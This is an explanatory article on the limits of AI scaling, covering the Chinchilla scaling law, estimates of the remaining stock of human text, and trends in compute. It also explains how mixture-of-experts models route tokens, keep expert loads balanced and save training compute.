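# Mixture-of-experts, test-time compute and other ways around the data and compute limits of AI scaling

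## What does scaling mean, and what limits it?

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. For several years large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, improved mainly in this way. Bigger training runs have since become more expensive and harder to supply, and developers have added methods that get more out of the same resources or use them at a different stage. Mixture-of-experts models run only part of their network for each piece of text. Reasoning models compute for longer before they answer. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at problems, and several other techniques get more training out of a limited supply of text. Researchers disagree about whether such methods extend scaling or only mask its limits, partly because the word "limit" covers at least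 four different things.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern model has billions of them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the general method: define a cost function that measures how badly the model does, adjust the parameters to make that cost as low as possible, then test the model on data not used in training, since it could otherwise do well by memorising.

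The main stage of training a language model is pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers train the base model on smaller sets of chosen examples, or reward it for good answers, so that it follows instructions and gets better at skills such as coding and reasoning.

Pretraining aims to minimize the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Chang's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives this formula and the one for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is easier to picture. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it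 were picking among seven equally likely tokens.

Developers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the training cost is close to

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from simple bookkeeping. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations, and the pass that works out how to adjust the parameters costs another four.

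### The Chinchilla law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power law of model size, so that each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about the same proportion. Their results implied that, for each tenfold increase in computation, developers should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

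Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) reached a very different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In all three estimates, the two should grow at close to the same rate, so ten times the budget calls for roughly 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

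Much of the disagreement with Kaplan's group comes from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers reduce it during a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if the reduction ends at about the same time as the training data. Kaplan's group used one schedule and one number of tokens for all its models, and took losses from partway through the runs, which were higher than a properly timed short run would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this error made training on less data look worse than it is and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and loss bends slightly as models grow, so results from very small models don't predict those of large ones well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traces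 the bias to early stages of training, before the models had converged. In a direct comparison at a budget of 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by Hoffmann's rule finished with a lower loss than a 4.74-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's.

The third of DeepMind's methods produced the formula that people now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The published coefficients were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

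To find the best model for a budget, a developer replaces D with C/6N in the formula for the loss, differentiates with respect to N and sets the result to zero. This gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, at which one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are about equal in experiments, the exponent is near zero and the ratio hardly changes with the budget. In practice it is about 20 tokens per parameter.

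Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, not 20. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their values were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which bring the best ratio back to around 20. The DeepMind group confirmed that the main cause of the error was a setting in its fitting software that made the optimisation stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper added to the error.

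Other fits differ too, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the literature, found that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each change the fitted law, including the recommended ratio. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is much better for showing how the quantities trade off against each other than for forecasting the precise loss of a run thousands of times larger.

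### A worked example

Chinchilla has N = 70 billion parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens, so training used 6ND, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the 2022 coefficients, the parameter penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16. Adding these to E = 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Now suppose no more text is available and the developer can only enlarge the model. The parameter penalty shrinks towards zero, but the data penalty stays the same, so the loss can't fall below 1.69 + 0.16, or about 1.85. The table shows how the loss changes as the model grows, both with the amount of text fixed and with it growing too.

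| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
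| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the 2022 coefficients, a model with four times the parameters and four times the text takes 16 times the compute and matches the loss of an infinitely large model trained on the original text. With the refit coefficients, matching that loss takes about 60 times the compute, because the refit attributes less of the loss to missing data. Both sets of coefficients imply a floor on the loss that a larger model can't get below without more text.

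### Four limits

Under the formula, returns diminish even with unlimited text and money. In the example, the part of the loss above E is 0.25. Making both the model and its training text ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute and cuts that part to 0.12. The next hundredfold increase in compute cuts it to 0.06. The loss never stops falling, but each hundredfold increase lowers it by only about half as much as the one before.

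People draw different conclusions from this curve. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers scaling laws rather bad news and expects progress to stall fairly soon unless AI speeds up research or a new kind of scaling emerges. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) stresses that the laws make progress predictable and that progress has remained economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Lu treats the compute in the formula as an abstract quantity of work, so the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers turn real resources into that work. The two views are mathematically compatible, but they differ on how fast efficiency improves and how much a small drop in loss is worth, and the loss curve doesn't show either.

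The stock of human text limits only D. Training sets typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and Common Crawl, the public web archive that most of them draw on, probably holds more than 100 trillion. The best-known estimate of the total stock comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

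The calculation appears in the revised version of a paper that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first released under the same title. It starts from Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimate that the indexed web holds around 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then lower this total because much web text is poor, and filtering experiments suggest that between 10% and 40% of it is usable without a significant loss of performance. They also raise it because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times, which they treat as multiplying the stock by up to five.

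"Running out" here means that a single training run uses a dataset as large as the entire effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central year. At the compute-optimal ratio, the stock is enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 85,000 times Chinchilla's. But developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, was overtrained tenfold. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

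These dates are quite uncertain, because earlier forecasts have shifted by years in both directions. The group's 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. It became obsolete when other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text a few times with little harm. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, moved the date earlier again, judging that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027. It expected images, video and synthetic (machine-written) text to fill the gap. Whatever the exact date, the stock of text is clearly finite, and the largest datasets are approaching it in size.

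Compute and money limit the product of N and D, however much text is available. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of frontier training runs had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If those trends continue, frontier training runs in 2030 would use 10^29 FLOP, on hardware that costs hundreds of billions of dollars and draws around 10 gigawatts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months.

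In the 2025 figures, the total installed capacity of leading AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, only about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. A single frontier run then occupied about 2.5% of that capacity. If both trends continued, one run would need every such chip in the world within roughly five to seven years, so the historical pace of training growth cannot continue indefinitely, even if investors remain willing to fund it. At the compute-optimal ratio, a run of 10^29 FLOP would also need about 40% more text than the effective stock contains. The compute and text limits are therefore likely to arrive at around the same time, which is one reason people confuse them.

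The irreducible loss, E, is the hardest of the four to interpret. It makes up 1.69 of the 1.94 in the example, so even a perfect model would still have most of that loss. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it by extending the fitted curve. Its value depends on the fit and on the text. It was 1.69 in the original paper, 1.82 in the refit, and about 1.87 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to results on C4, a collection of web pages.

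E is the lowest possible error in predicting a certain kind of text, where the writer could often have chosen a different next word. It does not limit how many mathematics problems a model can solve or how long a program it can write. Scores on a particular test can rise steeply while the loss flattens near E, and they can also stall while the loss falls steeply. This distinction between loss and ability matters when interpreting the reports of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025.

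### "Post-scaling" and three tests

Despite the name, most "post-scaling" methods still scale something. A mixture-of-experts model increases the total number of parameters while limiting how many it uses for each token. A reasoning model writes more tokens for each answer. Reinforcement learning increases the number of practice attempts, and Epoch AI notes that more compute in this kind of training also yields more capable models. Even synthetic data generation uses more compute to produce more text. The Chinchilla formula describes none of this well because it predicts only pretraining loss, from only N and D, so judging the newer methods requires other criteria.

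An extension here means a method that keeps improving results as developers put more resources into it and that adds new abilities. A patch improves results only up to a limit set by the base model. Three questions help to distinguish them.

*Do gains continue as developers spend more?* A method passes this test if loss keeps falling as spending grows, and fails if loss flattens out at a level that more spending can't lower. Diminishing returns alone don't fail a method, since pretraining has them too. Enlarging a model while keeping its training text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens fails, because no number of extra parameters would lower the loss by more than about 0.08. Enlarging the model and the text together passes until the text runs out.

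A method can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve new problems, by making it reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. To check, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the base model needs a thousand attempts to solve a problem and the improved model needs one, the method may be extremely valuable, but the base model could already solve the problem.

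Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run but uses up the stock of text sooner. Repeating data delays the data limit without removing it. Epoch AI allows for repetition to increase the effective stock fivefold, but it reported in 2025 that training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, a stock five times larger lasts about a year and a half longer.

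## How does a mixture-of-experts model work?

In the formula C = 6ND, N stands for both the size of a dense model and the work it does on each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model separates the two by using only a small fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, stacks of several dozen similar layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer updates that vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. An MoE model replaces this single network with a set of independent experts, each usually a feed-forward network of the same size, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling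 Law of Mixture-of-Experts*).

### One token's path through a layer

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 routed experts in each MoE layer and uses 16 of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, describes the steps. The token arrives as a vector of 7,168 numbers. The router multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights to get 896 scores, one per expert, and a sigmoid function converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. The router adds a small correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest corrected scores. It then divides those experts' uncorrected scores by their sum to get weights that add up to 1. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. Two shared experts also process every token, regardless of the scores.

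In symbols, the output for a token x is

y = Σ_shared f_i(x) + Σ_selected p_e f_e(x), where p_e = s_e / Σ_selected s_j

Here f_e(x) is the output of expert e, s_e is its score and p_e is its weight. Experts that are not selected have a weight of zero, so the computer saves computation by skipping them.

If a layer uses two of its four routed experts per token, and the experts' scores for a token are 0.88, 0.62, 0.73 and 0.27, the router picks the first and third, with weights of 0.88/1.61 = 0.55 and 0.73/1.61 = 0.45. If the first expert outputs 2.0 at some position in the vector and the third outputs 1.0, their combined output there is 1.55.

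The same calculation works for a full-sized model. Each routed expert in Kimi K3 works on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers and has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. According to Kimi's model card, 92 of the 93 layers are MoE layers. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that total parameters equal active parameters plus those of the experts the router did not select. For Kimi K3, the 880 unselected experts in each of 92 layers hold 2.67 trillion parameters. Adding the 104 billion active parameters gives 2.78 trillion, in line with the published total of 2.8 trillion. The selected routed experts account for only about 49 billion of the active parameters. The rest are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through, which is why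 the model uses one routed expert in 56 but one parameter in 27.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this design famous in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. At two operations per active parameter, processing a token takes about 74 billion FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the 1.34 trillion needed by a dense model of the same total size. This ratio is approximate because counting parameters leaves out some of the work in attention, as Wan and colleagues point out. It also overstates the compute saved at equal quality, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably reach a lower loss.

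Memory use does not shrink in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts and so the whole model has to stay loaded. Wan and colleagues therefore account for computation, active parameters and total parameters separately. Three of their designs needed almost the same computation per token, but their total sizes ranged from 5.3 billion to 10 billion parameters.

### Why routers collapse, and how developers prevent it

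Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. At the start of training the experts differ only by chance, and some get slightly higher scores. Experts learn only from the tokens they process, so the higher-scoring ones improve first. The router then learns to score them higher still and sends them more tokens. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described this self-reinforcing loop in 2017. The rarely used experts stay close to their random starting state and take up memory without contributing much.

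Imbalance also slows the hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips. With 32 chips, each would hold 28 of Kimi K3's routed experts per layer, and the whole group has to wait for the chip with the most tokens. A common measure of imbalance, called MaxVio in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), is the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, minus one. That paper's test model has 256 routed experts per layer and uses six per token, so a batch of 256,000 tokens would give each expert 6,000 tokens on average. If the busiest expert received 9,000, MaxVio would be 0.5.

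The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that developers add to the prediction loss during training. In the version from Google's Switch Transformer, the penalty is proportional to

E × Σ f_e P_e

where E is the number of experts, f_e the share of tokens that expert e receives and P_e the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, a perfectly even split gives a value of 1, and sending everything to one expert gives 4. The trouble is that the penalty competes with the main goal of training. If developers set its strength too high, the router spreads tokens evenly at the expense of predicting text well, and if they set it too low, the imbalance returns.

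Bias-based balancing, which DeepSeek used in V3, avoids most of this conflict. When selecting experts, the router adds a correction, called a bias, to each expert's score. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose the second expert in the four-expert example has a bias of 0.15. Its total of 0.77 beats the third expert's 0.73, so the router selects it instead. The bias affects only this selection, and the weights of the selected experts still come from their uncorrected scores, at 0.59 and 0.41.

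According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's newer models change each bias in steps of 0.001 and keep a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3 because routing and optimization become what its launch post (Kimi, 2026) calls "first-order challenges" when a model uses so few of its experts. Its method, Quantile Balancing, calculates the corrections directly from the distribution of router scores, so developers don't have to choose a step size. The load can still surge briefly. According to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Kimi K3's training system handles these surges by copying experts to other chips as it runs.

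Training can still be unstable when loads are balanced. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss while training V4 and traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. They stopped the jumps by having the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so they turned it on only after a jump and then went back to normal training. They say they don't fully understand why it works.

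### From Shazeer to DeepSeekMoE

Researchers began combining several expert networks in the early 1990s, but usually ran all the experts on every input. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used a router that selected only a few out of thousands of experts for each input, which let them build a model of 137 billion parameters before Transformers had become standard. GShard, which Google researchers published in 2020, put MoE layers into a Transformer. To fit the model onto hardware, it spread the experts over as many as 2,048 chips and capped the number of tokens each expert could accept. In 2021, the Switch Transformer simplified routing by sending each token to one expert instead of two, which reduced computation and traffic between chips. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters.

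These models used fairly large experts, and DeepSeekMoE (2024) addressed two weaknesses of that design. Each large expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of token, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

To address the first weakness, DeepSeek's researchers split each expert into smaller ones and had the router select proportionally more of them, which makes routing more flexible while keeping computation about the same. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations, but after each expert is split into four, it picks 8 of 64 and has about 4.4 billion. To address the second, they added shared experts to hold the common knowledge needed for every token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

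Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, tested both ideas in 446 training runs. Models with shared experts did significantly better than models without them. They did best when shared experts made up between 13% and 31% of the active experts, though the exact share made little difference. Splitting experts helped only up to a point. Loss fell as the number of active experts rose to around seven, then increased. DeepSeek's V4 models match this closely, with six routed experts and one shared expert per token. Kimi K3 uses 18 in total. The Tencent runs went no higher than 9 billion parameters, even in the tests of the fitted formula, so they are weak evidence against Kimi K3's design, which is 300 times larger.

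Kimi K3 can use more experts partly because it compresses each token's vector before the routed experts process it. Nvidia researchers proposed this in *LatentMoE* (2026). Halving the length of the vector halves both the number of parameters loaded for each routed expert and the traffic between chips. The developer can then use the saving to double both the number of experts and the number active per token.

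### How large are current models?

The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now four times the size of DeepSeek-V3. The table's figures for DeepSeek's V4 models come from the company's technical report, and those for V4.1-Flash come from its announcement (DeepSeek, 2026). The Kimi figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026). The others come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government project; *K2-Horizon* (2026); and, for the French company Mistral, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

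| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
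| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) | 69, 35 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of Kimi K3's successor on 5 November. DeepSeek is phasing out V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash, which activates half as many parameters to read a token as to write one.

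Adding experts is the simplest way to raise the total number of parameters without raising the number active for each token. A.X K2 has 256 routed experts per layer and its predecessor had 192, but both use 33 billion parameters per token. Across generations, though, size is a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the same size as V3. V4-Flash has less than half as many total parameters and about a third as many active ones, but its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better data and training methods as well as the architecture.

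### Are the experts specialists?

The router learns during training how to choose experts. Nobody assigns them subjects such as medicine or law, despite what the name suggests. The router makes new choices for every token in every layer, which in Kimi K3 comes to 1,472 selections of a routed expert per token.

Researchers disagree about what those choices depend on. Some have found experts that are used more for particular subjects, while others have found that routing depends mainly on the token's identity or on syntax. DeepSeek's V4 models show that not every layer needs to route by subject. In their first three MoE layers, a fixed function of the token's ID number picks the experts, so a given token goes to the same ones whether it appears in a medical paper or a joke.

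Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They measured how much the individual neurons that make up each expert contributed to the output of six MoE models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code texts. For each kind of text, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

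So the models do specialise by subject, but in individual neurons rather than whole experts. For a typical kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held more than their share of the neurons that mattered only to that kind. Together, these experts held 66–83% of such neurons, but they also held neurons that served other subjects. The router sent matching text to them more often, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The format of the task mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free-form writing on similar material shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%.

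An expert that responds to only one kind of input may still be unnecessary. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examined Kimi-VL, a model that handles both images and text, and found 144 experts that responded only to images. When the researchers switched off the balancing bias, only 53 such experts remained and the model behaved the same. Load balancing had created most of the apparent vision specialists by spreading image tokens over more experts, and removing these specialists lowered test scores by at most two points.

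## How much compute does sparsity save, and does it save data?

An MoE model reaches a given loss with less training compute than a dense model. Estimates of the saving range from about twofold to more than tenfold, depending on the design, the size of the run and what the comparison holds fixed. Most of these studies report efficiency leverage or an equivalent measure. Efficiency leverage is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. There is much less evidence that MoE models save training text.

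### A sevenfold saving

The most detailed measurements of leverage come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), in which Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group in China trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, because settings that suit dense models can put MoE models at a disadvantage. They then varied one design feature at a time, at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Loss fell steadily as the share of active experts shrank, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%. As in the Tencent runs, splitting experts into smaller ones helped only up to a point.

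Their results fit one formula, in which A is the share of experts that are active, C is the training compute, and G measures how finely the experts are split (twice the length of the token vector, divided by the internal width of one expert):

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(−k), where k = 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)² − 1.23

The paper's main prediction is for a model with 3.1% of its experts active and G = 12, trained with 10^22 FLOP. For this model, the bracket is 0.0473 and k is 0.65, so the leverage is 7.2. (The logarithm bases used here are those that reproduce the published prediction.) The terms in G increase leverage most when G is about 11. Extra experts bring diminishing returns because of the constant 0.0163. At 10^22 FLOP, even an unlimited number of inactive experts would raise the leverage only to about 14.

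To test the prediction, the group trained two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta, the MoE model, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them per token, while the dense model has 6.1 billion. The dense model learned faster at first, but their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Across a wide set of benchmarks, the MoE model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. By the 6ND rule, the MoE run used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense run about 3.7 × 10^22, so the saving was about sevenfold, as predicted.

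### One law, term by term

A leverage formula gives the size of the saving but doesn't explain where it comes from. For that it helps to look at a law for the loss itself. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted one at Amazon to roughly 150 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

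The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law, where N is the total number of parameters, active or not. S is the sparsity, the share of parameters that a token does not use, so 1−S is the active share. G again measures how finely the experts are split, though on a different scale from Tian's. The table applies the published coefficients to a design the paper recommends for a cluster of 256 GPUs: 14.5 billion active parameters, S = 0.956, G = 4 and 1.42 trillion tokens.

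| Term | What it represents | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| a/N^α | Penalty for a finite number of total parameters | 0.525 |
| b/D^β | Penalty for a finite amount of text | 0.270 |
| c/(1−S)^λ | Penalty for using only a small share of the parameters | 0.270 |
| j/((1−S)^δ N^γ G^η) | Further sparsity penalty, smaller in large models and with fine experts | 0.012 |
| e | Constant | 0.313 |
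| Sum | | 1.390 |

Adding experts while holding the active parameters and the tokens fixed leaves training compute unchanged. Raising S from 0.90 to 0.98 takes the model from 145 billion to 725 billion total parameters. The first term falls by 0.089, but the two sparsity penalties together rise by about 0.062, so the loss drops only from 1.407 to 1.380. Getting the same drop from more text would take about two-thirds more tokens.

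The split between the terms is less certain than their sum. Sarkar and colleagues report that the data determine only two of the exponents, β and η, well, and that the other coefficients can change together with little effect on the fit. The recommended design also needs about 150 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the law.

### Where the saving stops

The studies agree that, with compute fixed and no limit on total size, sparser models do better over the range tested. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found this at every compute budget it tested. As sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Each token therefore took less compute, so the same budget covered more tokens.

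The result changes once total size is fixed. A sparser model then uses fewer parameters per token, and below some level each token gets too little computation. Abnar and colleagues found a best sparsity for each total size, which was higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets. A denser model therefore suits a developer with limited memory and a lot of compute.

In the 446-run study from Tencent, Zhao and colleagues held total size and training tokens fixed and let compute rise with the active share. They calculated that loss is lowest with 20% to 43% of parameters active, for models with a trillion down to 20 billion total parameters. This does not contradict the Apple and Ant Group studies, because they look for the best model at a given amount of training compute, whereas the Tencent calculation finds the best model regardless of compute.

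They also give a "practical" range of 5% to 9%, the point at which activating another 1% of the parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.005. With a stricter cut-off of 0.001, the range would be 11% to 22%, so it depends heavily on how small an improvement still counts as worthwhile. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, the looser cut-off gives 5%, close to the 5.5% that DeepSeek chose.

Experts take up memory even when they are idle. One of Amazon's test models has 250 billion parameters but uses only 8.5 billion for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 500 gigabytes, more than two of the study's GPUs can hold together. The 8.5 billion active parameters would take 17 gigabytes. Training needs more memory for the optimizer state and intermediate results.

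Traffic between chips is the other large overhead. In every MoE layer, a token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more GPUs helped within a single eight-GPU machine but hurt beyond it, where connections are slower. Small experts also split the work into many small matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle inefficiently. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design they evaluated took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse, and the design with the finest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the coarsest.

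This is why the compute-optimal design can be the wrong one to train. Developers pay for GPUs by the hour, but a FLOP budget counts every FLOP the same, however long the hardware takes to deliver it. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has 32 GPUs for five days. The law's optimum is the sparsest model allowed, with 1.5% of parameters active, but the cluster can't finish that training run in time. If each design instead trains on as many tokens as it can process in the five days, a less sparse model has a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one. That is more than the gain from the fivefold increase in total parameters above.

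Choosing the design that keeps the GPUs busiest can also lead to a higher loss. For 256 GPUs and 20 days, the design with the lowest predicted loss has 96 experts per layer, and each token uses two of them plus a shared expert. This design uses only 12.4% of the hardware's peak capacity for useful computation. A denser design would complete 58% more useful FLOP in the same time but still end with a higher loss. Across a range of cluster sizes and training times, the best active share stayed between about 3.7% and 8.5%, with no clear trend as budgets grew. Most of the large models listed in the previous section fall within that range, though Kimi K2 and two of DeepSeek's recent models are sparser.

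The evidence from real training is more limited. Sarkar and colleagues trained four designs on the same kind of hardware, and the designs' speeds ranked in the predicted order. At equal FLOP, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters and very fine experts had lower loss for much of the run than one with 8.5 billion active parameters and coarser experts, but it ran about 18% slower. At equal hardware cost, the larger model overtook it much earlier than at equal FLOP, although their losses ended close together. The smaller model was slightly less sparse, so this comparison mainly shows the slowdown from fine experts.

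A developer can probably choose an architecture that suits its cluster without giving up much performance. Wan and colleagues, who trained more than 670 MoE models, found that the range of designs with nearly the best loss gets wider as compute grows.

### Does the saving grow with scale?

If MoE saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, it would shift the loss curve sideways without making it steeper. A leverage of 2, for example, would have the same effect as doubling the compute budget once. If leverage grows with the budget, the curve has a larger exponent, so sparsity improves the returns to scaling and becomes more valuable with each generation of models.

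Tian and colleagues found that leverage grows with compute. For the design with 3.1% of experts active and G = 12, their formula gives a leverage of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 7.2 at 10^22 and 11.5 at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute raises leverage by about 26%, equivalent to giving the MoE model's loss curve an exponent about 10% larger than the dense model's. The effect is real but modest, and the 10^24 figure lies far beyond the data. The main experiments covered a hundredfold range of compute, and the test with Ling-mini-beta added a single comparison at a larger scale.

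The results from Abnar and colleagues at Apple are consistent with this. They found no significant difference between compute budgets in how steeply loss fell with sparsity. Since the loss curve flattens as budgets grow, getting the same drop in loss by adding compute takes a larger multiple in a large run than in a small one.

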